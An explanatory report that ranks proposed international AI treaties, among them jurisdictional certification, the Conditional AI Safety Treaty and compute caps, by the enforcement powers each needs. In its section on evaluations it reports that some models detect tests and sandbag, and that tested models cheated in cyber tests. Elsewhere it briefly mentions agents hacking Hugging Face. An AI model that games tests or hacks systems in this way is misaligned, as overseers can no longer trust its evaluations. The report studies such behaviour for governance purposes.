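# International AI treaty proposals ranked by the enforcement powers they require

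## What AI treaty proposals try to limit, and the powers they can grant

International AI treaty proposals are published designs for agreements under which states would limit, or at least jointly monitor, the development of the most capable AI systems. Researchers and campaign groups have written most of them, largely since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023), counted forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies of various kinds. The designs range from schemes that certify national regulators to a world authority with the final say over advanced AI. The concerns behind them are that AI could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, and that people could lose control of AI systems altogether.

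*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives three reasons that recur in the proposals it reviews for using a treaty rather than leaving each country to regulate its own companies. The supply chain for AI hardware crosses many borders, so checking it takes cooperation. The harms also cross borders. And a government that restrains its own developers may fear that a rival will pull ahead. This fear makes enforcement important, because a government has little reason to restrain its companies unless it can find out whether its rivals are doing the same and respond if they are not.

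A treaty binds only its parties, the states that have joined it. Much of the difficulty in designing these treaties comes from non-parties that have chips.

### Why most proposals regulate computing power

A developer produces a modern AI model in a training run, in which specialised chips process a large body of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. The amount of computing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplications. Most treaty designs set a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which states would monitor, license or ban a training run.

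There are two arguments for limiting computing power, or compute. The first is that compute is a rough measure of what a model can do, because models have tended to become more capable as developers used more compute to train them, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The second is that compute is easier to control than algorithms, which can be sent by email. Sastry and colleagues, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, describe compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A big data centre uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide, a seller can refuse to ship chips, and an inspector can count them. The supply of advanced chips also depends on a few firms. NVIDIA in the United States designs many of the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their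 finest features.

Many designs require tests for dangerous abilities once a run has crossed the threshold, but test results alone are a poor trigger for regulatory action. A model must be trained before it can be tested, whereas a regulator can estimate the compute for a run before it begins. Small changes to a test's wording can also shift the score considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

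The thresholds differ by several orders of magnitude. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and an executive order by President Biden, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found figures ranging from 10²¹ FLOP, in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI.

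An NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one H100 would take about a month to perform 10²¹ FLOP, and reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time would take ten thousand H100s. An agency enforcing the lower limit would therefore have to monitor individual workstations, while one enforcing the higher limit could concentrate on large data centres. Because chips differ in speed, proposals often state the size of a cluster in H100-equivalents. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents computes as fast as 1,000 H100s, whatever chips it contains.

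Some proposals set several thresholds for AI training. Training above the lowest threshold requires oversight, training above the next is allowed only in a shared international laboratory, and training above the highest is prohibited.

Compute is still an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities. Scaling laws describe patterns that researchers have observed in past models, and they may not hold for the next one. Drafters also disagree about whether to count only the initial training or also the compute that developers later use to refine and run a model. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties review their threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, writing about thresholds in general, suggest a review every couple of months. The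 alternatives to compute seem worse, though. Nobody has a standard way to measure the quality of training data, and the number of parameters in a model (the internal numbers that training adjusts) correlates with compute anyway and is harder to monitor.

### Five powers, from monitoring to force

A threshold has no effect unless someone can act on it. An enforcement power is something an agreement lets a state or agency do to detect, prevent, punish or stop a breach. Nearly all the enforcement powers in the proposals fall into five types.

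| Power | What the holder may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collect declarations, track chips, inspect sites and use intelligence to learn whether states keep the rules | Inspectors count the chips in a data centre and check the total against the manufacturer's sales records |
| Licensing | Require permission before a training run, and refuse or halt the run | An agency turns down a company that wants to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP |
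| Sanctions | Impose economic, financial, travel or trade penalties on a state, including denial of chips | Exporting countries stop selling chips to a state that concealed a data centre |
| Seizure | Take, remove or remotely disable chips and equipment | Inspectors load the chips from the concealed data centre onto lorries |
| Force | Sabotage AI facilities or attack them militarily | An air force destroys the data centre |

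This ranking reflects how far each power intrudes on an unwilling state, not how effective it is. A country with no chip industry, for example, might suffer more from an export ban than from losing one cluster. The powers also differ in how much they depend on the target state's consent. Inspectors need entry visas, and an agency that refuses a licence relies on the courts and police of the country where the data centre stands to enforce its decision. Other states can impose sanctions without the target's permission. Seizure requires either entering the building or having fitted the chips with an off-switch beforehand, and entering over the host government's objection may amount to force.

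The significance of a power in a draft treaty depends partly on who holds it. A national regulator that halts a domestic company's training run is using an ordinary power of government, but allowing a foreign agency to give the same order would be a large transfer of sovereignty. Scholefield and colleagues recommend something in between, an international network of AI safety institutes with the authority to pause development. A single state can also hold some powers without a treaty. Maas and Villalobos give the example of export controls at chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

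Powers also differ by target, which can be a company, a party to the treaty or a non-party. A party has agreed to the rules and perhaps to the penalties, while a non-party has agreed to neither. This distinction also helps clarify terms that drafters use loosely. In *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants every country to exclude from its market any AI company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. This looks like a trade sanction, but it is closer to licensing because it falls on companies and each government applies it at its own border.

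### How the ranking works

This report ranks each proposal by the highest enforcement power it needs. It also gives each proposal two marks, one for the powers its text grants and one for the powers needed to achieve its aim if a capable state refused to comply.

Suppose a treaty bans every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP unless an international agency has licensed it, and grants no other powers. A party to the treaty that has plenty of its own chips announces that it will train a larger model anyway. The agency refuses the licence, but the party's police do nothing and the run goes ahead. This treaty is rated "licensing" for the powers it grants and at least "sanctions" for the powers it needs. If sanctions would take effect too slowly to stop the run, the rating for needed powers rises to seizure or force.

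Drafters have a reason to leave such a gap, since states will more readily sign a text that does not mention bombing. Some may also expect governments to take the harsher measures themselves when they are needed. But the gap is not inevitable. An agreement that aims only to have states share reports of AI accidents probably needs no power beyond monitoring, and a sanctions clause would give it more power than its purpose requires.

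The mark for powers written in deserves more confidence than the mark for powers needed, because anyone can check it against the text. The powers needed are a judgement, and people who agree about the text may still disagree about how determined the refusing state would be, how many chips it could make for itself and how soon it would reach the forbidden capability. The assumption that a state refuses to comply is deliberately harsh, since monitoring would be enough if every state complied willingly.

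### The families of design

The main proposals fall into five families. Some treaties set common standards and leave enforcement to national governments. Compute caps forbid unlicensed training above a set amount of compute. In a halt or slowdown, the United States and China would agree to stop or delay frontier training (training the most capable models of the day) and get other countries to join. Joint-laboratory designs move the most advanced work into one international facility and ban it everywhere else. The most centralised designs give a world authority, or even a single decision-maker, control over advanced AI worldwide.

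Maas and Villalobos cover a wider range of institutions. Of their seven models, one covers the enforcement of standards or restrictions and another covers joint research. The others include bodies that would build scientific consensus, set norms or share the benefits of AI. These need little enforcement power, since no state can breach a scientific assessment. A joint laboratory needs none either, unless it has a monopoly, because the ban on outside development moves it up the scale. The Korean news report *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026) describes a proposal that President Macron of France made at the UN in September 2026 for countries to pool money and computing power to build an open-source model together, which would not require anyone to stop training their own models.

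### Where politics stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international agreement sets a binding limit on frontier training. Governments have issued declarations instead, and nearly all of them go no higher than monitoring on the scale of five powers.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess AI and a "global dialogue" at which states discuss rules for it. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. That summer, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. On 21 September the panel warned that existing safeguards were failing. The same day, twenty-two leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, which the President of Finland's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want companies to test models before release and governments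 to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification (a form of monitoring) and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. They do not propose letting the institution refuse anyone permission to train a model. Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa were among the original signatories, but the United States and China were not.

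A day later, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Less than an hour after that, President Trump told the same assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Xinhua reported in *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) that the Justice Department would keep watch instead. Trump also wants to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence". In the treaty literature, superintelligence means only AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and several proposals would ban it.

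Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing alone. After a summit in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthrough. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in November that a dialogue on AI had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An incident channel lets each government ask the other what happened but doesn't give either one a right to inspect.

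A smaller group of six countries, including France, Canada and the Netherlands, signed a more detailed declaration in Paris on 9 November, together with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada released, they undertake to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the findings that are not sensitive. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. Any authority to refuse or halt a run would therefore stay with national governments, and would exist only where national law provides it.

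The UK will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) set out four guardrails on 30 November in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham: We need to draw a line in the sand*. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good ends such as medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Disclosure and outside checks are forms of monitoring. "Step in" could mean a power to halt a run, but the announcement does not specify who would step in, or against whom.

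*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain also intends to seek this agreement before passing its own dedicated AI law. If the compact leaves enforcement to its members, Britain, which proposed it, may have no such law to enforce it with. A larger obstacle, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), is that the effort needs the support of the United States and China. The G20's own recent *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September, instead opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth.

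One AI treaty already exists, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of forty-six states and is separate from the European Union. The convention covers the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no compute threshold. Each party agrees to provide remedies under its own legal system, maintain its own oversight bodies, and report its actions to a conference of the parties. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. The convention gives no international body the power to inspect a data centre or halt a training run. Scholefield and colleagues list it among the efforts that many researchers consider insufficient for advanced AI. On the scale of powers, it grants only a weak form of monitoring,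 self-reporting, and leaves all stronger powers to the governments that signed.

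## Treaties that leave enforcement to national governments

Two designs require very little central power and leave each government to stop the companies based in its country. In the first, an international body certifies countries that regulate AI properly, and members restrict trade with countries that have no certificate. In the second, each government promises to pause training runs that public experts judge too dangerous.

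### Jurisdictional certification

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum safety standards and certify states, rather than companies or models, for meeting them. The IAIO is modelled on three existing regimes: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the anti-money-laundering Financial Action Task Force (FATF). It would cover only civilian AI, meaning all systems except those built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence.

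To earn a certificate, a state must write the standards into its own law and show that it can enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch standards that would require three kinds of national licence. A developer would need a licence for any model above a compute threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to describe the training procedure, data and hardware to the regulator in advance. The developer would also need a company licence, which would depend on its security and past conduct. A data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need the third kind of licence, and its operator could not sell computing to unlicensed firms or projects.

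The two example figures are consistent, since 1,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. But a company with 500 H100s could finish the same run in two months in a building that needs no licence. The model would still need a licence, so the regulator would depend on the developer to disclose it.

A state without the expertise to regulate AI companies could ask the IAIO to monitor them, but would still impose any penalties itself.

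The certificate matters because certified states would restrict trade with uncertified ones. They would pass laws that admit AI products only if every country in the supply chain is certified. This rule would also cover AI used to develop a product, so a certified country could turn away a car because its designers had used a model trained in an uncertified country. Certified states could also stop exporting chips and AI models to uncertified states.

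In the basic version, each state decides whether to adopt these restrictions. In a stronger version, adopting them is a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading with outsiders could lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual weakness of international enforcement, which is that some government has to find the political will to punish a violator, and each would prefer that another did it. Here the punishment is already in domestic law, and governments would need political will to avoid imposing it.

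The proposal gives little detail on how the IAIO would withdraw a certificate, but the grounds are clearer. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from the research centre where several of the proposal's authors worked, states that a state could lose its trading relationships if its rules are too lax or it fails to enforce them. Suppose a certified state stops policing its largest AI company. The IAIO's auditors find out and the organisation withdraws the certificate, so other members refuse the state's AI products and stop selling it chips. Only the state's own government has the authority to halt the company, which can go on training throughout unless that government changes course.

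This works best against a state that needs its trading partners more than they need it. Trager and colleagues concede that if a key market left the stronger version, others could follow until the agreement shrank to the voluntary version or collapsed. For example, a country whose businesses depend on American models might well give up its own certificate rather than ban them.

The import ban would also be hard to enforce. Timber certifiers track wood by auditing each firm that handles it, but a trained model is a file that anyone can copy, and a customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a car which model wrote its software. Trager and colleagues accept that controls designed for physical goods would have to change.

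### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed this treaty in TIME in November 2024, and Scholefield and colleagues set out its provisions in 2025. They want it to cover both military and civilian models and consider the United States and China essential parties.

National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the compute threshold, for which the treaty gives no figure. The institutes or other public bodies would audit each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security, to see whether thieves could steal the model, and its governance, to see whether staff manage risks properly. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing each used.

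An "unacceptable risk" triggers the pause, whether it comes from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. The version in TIME had a narrower trigger, AI that gets "too close to loss of control", and left the institutes to decide how close that is. It suggested that a developer might have to show a risk below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, which it described as the threshold accepted for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite a nuclear figure five times as high, a US goal of less than one chance in 10,000 (0.01 per cent) a year of damage to a reactor's core. Neither number helps much yet, because nobody has an accepted way to calculate the chance that people will lose control of a model.

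The treaty's summary gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but the provisions are weaker. If the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, states "should ensure" a pause, so the order that a company must obey comes from a government. The provisions do not specify what happens if two institutes disagree. The developer's home institute would probably have the most influence, because Marta Ziosi and colleagues (cited by Scholefield and colleagues) expect that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own jurisdiction.

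A government that ignored its institute would breach the treaty, but no penalty would follow. Other parties might detect the breach through customs data, financial records or a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another state's request). The treaty lets them decide how to respond. According to the TIME article, powerful signatories would check on one another out of self-interest. Scholefield and colleagues regard trade and a share in AI's benefits as the most promising incentives to join and comply, but include neither in the treaty's provisions.

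### The case for leaving enforcement at home

A small group of countries could begin either scheme without waiting for a world agency. The IAIO might not need a treaty. Trager and colleagues point out that neither the body that manages internet domain names nor the International Organization for Standardization was founded by treaty. Formal agreements can also be quick. In 1944, fifty-two governments negotiated the convention that founded the ICAO in about a month.

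Scholefield and colleagues think security audits, checks on cloud customers and incident reporting could start now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that their treaty, like several others, depends on technology that is not yet ready, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. The objection is only partly fair, because the treaty makes chip tracking conditional on further research and also relies on customs and financial records. Simpler methods miss things, though. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Trager and colleagues suggest a licensing threshold for data centres of a tenth of that size.

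Neither scheme has started yet. Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit would lead to agreed milestones for the regime within six months. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026), which Trager co-wrote, cites wider participation in summits, a declaration from New Delhi and the UN's new dialogue on AI as progress, but none of these provides the certification that the regime would require.

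Both designs also require governments to give up little sovereignty. National regulators would inspect the leading companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to steal trade secrets, as some states are believed to have done through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Trager and colleagues think trade law would probably allow the import ban, because the main trade agreements contain exceptions for safety and essential security interests.

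Aviation is the closest precedent for these treaties. The ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs its own assessments against ICAO standards and can bar a failing country's airlines from the United States, and China and the European Union have related rules. Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for much of the improvement. An important difference is that a state shut out of AI markets still has its model, whereas an airline that cannot land abroad loses the business it wanted.

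The precedent from finance has a similar limit. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. This shows that pressure from an international body can change national rules, but the figures do not measure money laundering itself, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on it is hard to assess. They also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties fail to achieve their aims and that those enforced through trade or finance do best. That finding supports the IAIO more than the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which does not tie enforcement to either.

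### Whether test results can justify a pause

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends heavily on evaluations, but the UK's AI Security Institute considers the science of evaluation "too nascent" to certify a model as safe. Testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm, and they still disagree about how to test a model together with the tools it uses.

Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that when a model is tested for dangerous abilities, a fail deserves more trust than a pass. A model that fails a biology test probably cannot help someone make a weapon, but one that passes may still be harmless, since answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. Righetti therefore wants tests that would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI help could make a bioweapon.

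But newer models have weakened this reassuring result. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit. Such a model might fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends keeping models' written reasoning readable to humans, giving outside testers standard access and strengthening safeguards after release. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute examined in cyber tests also broke the rules. The institute reads transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its results.

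A defender of the treaty can reply that ordering a pause requires less certainty than certifying safety. The AI Security Institute says evaluations give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". The treaty adds security and governance audits, and institutes may also demand a safety case, in which the developer presents evidence that its risks stay below a stated level.

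This reply works when a test finds danger, but it doesn't settle what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be. The treaty's provisions conflict on this point. They require the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they also call for a pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. On the first reading, today's evaluations could stop almost every model above the threshold. On the second, a dangerous model could go ahead because nobody had proved the danger in time. Drafters would have to choose, and the first reading is closer to the treaty's purpose.

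### States as judges of their own companies

A government that wants its companies to win has a reason to regulate them leniently. The IAIO would partly address this by having outsiders check the regulator's work, though not inspect the leading companies. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared this kind of check to a lift inspection, where a sign that "the owner of the house has inspected it" would be less credible than one from an outside inspector. The IAIO's board might make this check less strict, however, because Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, which would give those states more say over the body that certifies them.

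The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies more on the institutes' independence. As public bodies, they are independent of the developers but not of their governments. The US institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). The UK institute is not a regulator, as the trade association techUK (2024) noted, so Britain would have to give some authority the power to enforce the institute's findings.

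The existing network of institutes is also not ready to order pauses. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety institutes" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and refocused it on the science of measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* lists ten members, and China is not among them. The network's joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers only automated tests of language models. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that the British and American institutes do not use standardised tests.

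Government AI institutes can test some foreign models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But a pause has to happen during training, when outsiders normally have no access to the model unless the developer or its government grants it.

Military projects are even harder to check. The IAIO would not cover them, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that national AI laws often exempt defence and national security. A government could therefore keep its certificate while training a frontier model for its army. Trager and colleagues reply that private companies lead the field, that arms control is slow, and that civilian rules would influence military practice. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty formally closes this gap, but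 in practice that depends on governments letting their institutes into secret programmes.

### Ratings for the two designs

| Design | Highest power written in | Highest power needed if a capable state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Sanctions | Sanctions to keep unsafe products out of members' markets; seizure or force to stop a dangerous model |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Licensing | Force |

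Jurisdictional certification has a "sanctions" rating because its import and export bans target states. The IAIO only monitors, and in the basic version its members may choose not to impose the bans. The rating for powers needed depends on what the standards are meant to achieve. If the aim is to keep unsafe products out of certified markets, a trade ban is enough whether or not the uncertified state cooperates. But Trager and colleagues also want to reduce threats to public safety, and a ban may fail to do that. A state with its own chips could train a dangerous model, and someone could steal it or put it online.

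The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is rated "licensing" because a developer above the threshold may continue only while the institutes accept the risk, although national governments hold the power to halt the run. Its aim requires much stronger enforcement than its text provides, since a single run could be enough for people to lose control of an AI system. If the United States or China overruled the institutes, the treaty would allow the other parties only to inspect and protest. Sanctions might work on a government that depended on imported chips and was still far from finishing the run. If the government already had the chips, the other parties would have to disable or remove them, which would probably take force if the government objected.

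## Compute caps enforced by licensing

A compute cap bans training above a fixed amount of compute and requires developers to get permission for large runs below it. This avoids the dispute over when a test result justifies a pause. Four published designs take this approach. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets out the treaty article by article. *A Narrow Path* (2025 edition), by Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, is a plan meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes something similar. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of chip controls that would let regulators halt large runs.

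### How licensing works

Lawfare, an American legal publication, uses Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a licence approving its data centre for training frontier models. OpenAI would apply for a second licence to train a particular model there, and a third to release it to customers. The training licence matters most for a treaty because once training finishes, the model exists and someone can steal it.

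The developer has to apply for a licence before the run, based on the chips and time it plans to use. A developer planning to use 10,000 H100s for three months, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would need a licence under a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Where the four designs set their limits

| Design | Banned above | Licensed, regulated or reported above | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap (2023) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | National governments, with an international agency still to be negotiated |
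| A Narrow Path | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Independent national regulators |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP per second when running a model | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | National agencies, then an international one as well |
| Compute Pause Button | No fixed figure; 10²⁵ FLOP is an example | Set by the licensing authority | A national regulator or treaty body |

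Two reported compute thresholds are misleading. Scholefield and colleagues gave 10²¹ FLOP for the 2023 treaty, but that is where regulation starts, and the ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten, whose comparison supplies the ceilings for *A Narrow Path*, list 10²⁵ FLOP as the Pause Button paper's threshold for prohibition. But the paper, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, mentions 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of the initial ceilings cited in regulatory proposals, and says that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny.

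The 2023 cap was already very strict when it was proposed. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight months earlier, and Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the cap. The treaty bans possession and use as well as development, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw the model. Miotti and Wasil's companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), argued that a cap would leave the vast majority of AI innovation unimpeded. That is harder to believe now, since a government that signed the treaty today would have to shut down nearly every leading commercial model.

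The text also has a drafting problem because it defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A developer could argue that its run contained hardly any of the operations that count under the treaty.

The later ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP was larger than any training run when Aguirre chose it in early 2025. It therefore did not affect existing models, which makes it easier to accept but also quicker to go out of date. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, the compute used to train top models grew 1.5-billionfold in fourteen years, multiplying by about 4.5 each year. At that pace, a developer would pass a ceiling set at ten times the compute of its latest model in about eighteen months.

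### What a licence demands, and what follows a refusal

Under the 2023 treaty, anyone developing a system between the two thresholds must show that they follow suitable safeguards. Miotti and Wasil's examples include information security, outside audits and predictions of dangerous abilities. The text does not specify whether developers must show this before the training run starts, so a government could comply by checking afterwards. Its emergency rules are firmer, requiring each state to have a tested plan for stopping a run before or just after it crosses the ceiling, and for cutting off online access to a dangerous model.

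*A Narrow Path* proposes a fuller licensing system, which ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* summarises. To get a training licence, a developer needs a detailed plan for managing risks, including how it would shut the system down. A data centre or cloud company running above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the speed of about 100 H100s, needs a compute licence and must track its hardware and identify its customers. A firm that builds products on a licensed model needs an application licence, which the regulator grants automatically unless the firm makes the model significantly more capable.

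The regulator could revoke licences, shut down projects, delete AI systems and pursue criminal charges against developers. In extreme cases it could dissolve a company and auction its assets. Some bans would also apply below the compute thresholds, including one on AI systems that improve other AI systems. One reader of *A Narrow Path* objected that this ban was too onerous to be popular. The reply was that it covers only "found systems", meaning software that computers produce by mathematical optimisation rather than code that people write. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT seems to fit that definition, so the ban would exempt ordinary software but little of modern AI.

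Aguirre's proposal requires developers to report runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, but bases permission mainly on a model's abilities. If a model is strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, the developer must register the training and get a safety case approved before release. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve a safety and security plan before training begins. These tiers could catch a dangerous model that used little compute. They also have the same weakness as evaluations, since the developer has to predict the model's abilities to know which tier applies.

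To enforce compute caps, Aguirre's proposal would require chips in any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second to get regular permission from a remote "governor". The chips would stop working without it. Several governors could share this power, so that the chips would run only if enough of them gave permission.

The Pause Button goes further and proposes licensing the chip itself. Each chip would receive a compute budget and count its own operations. When the budget ran out, the chip would shut down or slow severely until the authority issued a new licence. The operator could load the licence from a physical device, so the method would work in a data centre with no internet connection. The authority could refuse to renew the licence if someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country. Regulators could also fine operators and seize illicit chips.

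Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that manufacturers could add a version of this to existing chips through a firmware update within about a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Tamper-proof hardware would be much harder to defeat but needs several years of research.

### Why two designs also limit computing speed

A ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP gives little warning if a developer already owns enough chips to break it quickly. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s, with a combined top speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent efficiency, it would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about nine and a half months. *A Narrow Path* caps speed at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or 10,000 H100s. With that hardware the same run would take nearly eight years:

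10²⁷ FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 7.9 years

A developer who ignored the ban but kept to the speed limit would need about eight years to finish a training run, which would give regulators years to notice. Epoch AI assumes that training runs last between two and nine months, so few companies would want to attempt one that long. The licensing thresholds have the same ratio, so a data centre just under 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would also need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

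The delay lasts only as long as no fast clusters exist. Linking ten sites at the legal limit would shorten the run to nine and a half months again if the links caused no loss of efficiency. Regulators therefore have to monitor both the size of data centres and the connections between them.

Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second applies to the computing an AI system does to produce outputs when in use, and would hardly slow training. Models can solve harder problems if they compute for longer before answering, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that rules based on the size of the initial training run overlook this. Aguirre also worries about systems that work too fast for people to supervise, comparing their nominal controller to a chief executive whose whole staff works a hundred times faster than the executive does.

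### Splitting and under-reporting runs

If a licence is required above 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer who wants to use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without one could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, save it, and describe the next stage of training as a new project. Whether this is legal depends on the counting rule. Aguirre would add up all the computing that contributed to a model, including later refinement and any larger model that generated its training data. That closes this loophole, but the rule exempts discarded trial models, so a developer could still train twenty models and keep the best.

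Splitting a training run is easier to forbid than to prove. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that a developer could evade limits on individual chips by dividing the work into small tasks. They discuss a proposed remedy in which each chip attaches a "receipt" to its results, so that an auditor could trace a model back to the start of training and add up the FLOP used. This depends on tamper-proof hardware, which does not exist yet. Limits on how many chips can work together are also becoming less effective, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models across separate sites with about a hundredth of the data traffic previously needed.

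Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating developers by a total, such as their yearly compute or research spending, instead of model by model. A company would then gain nothing by splitting up a training run, though several companies that secretly pooled their work might still avoid regulation.

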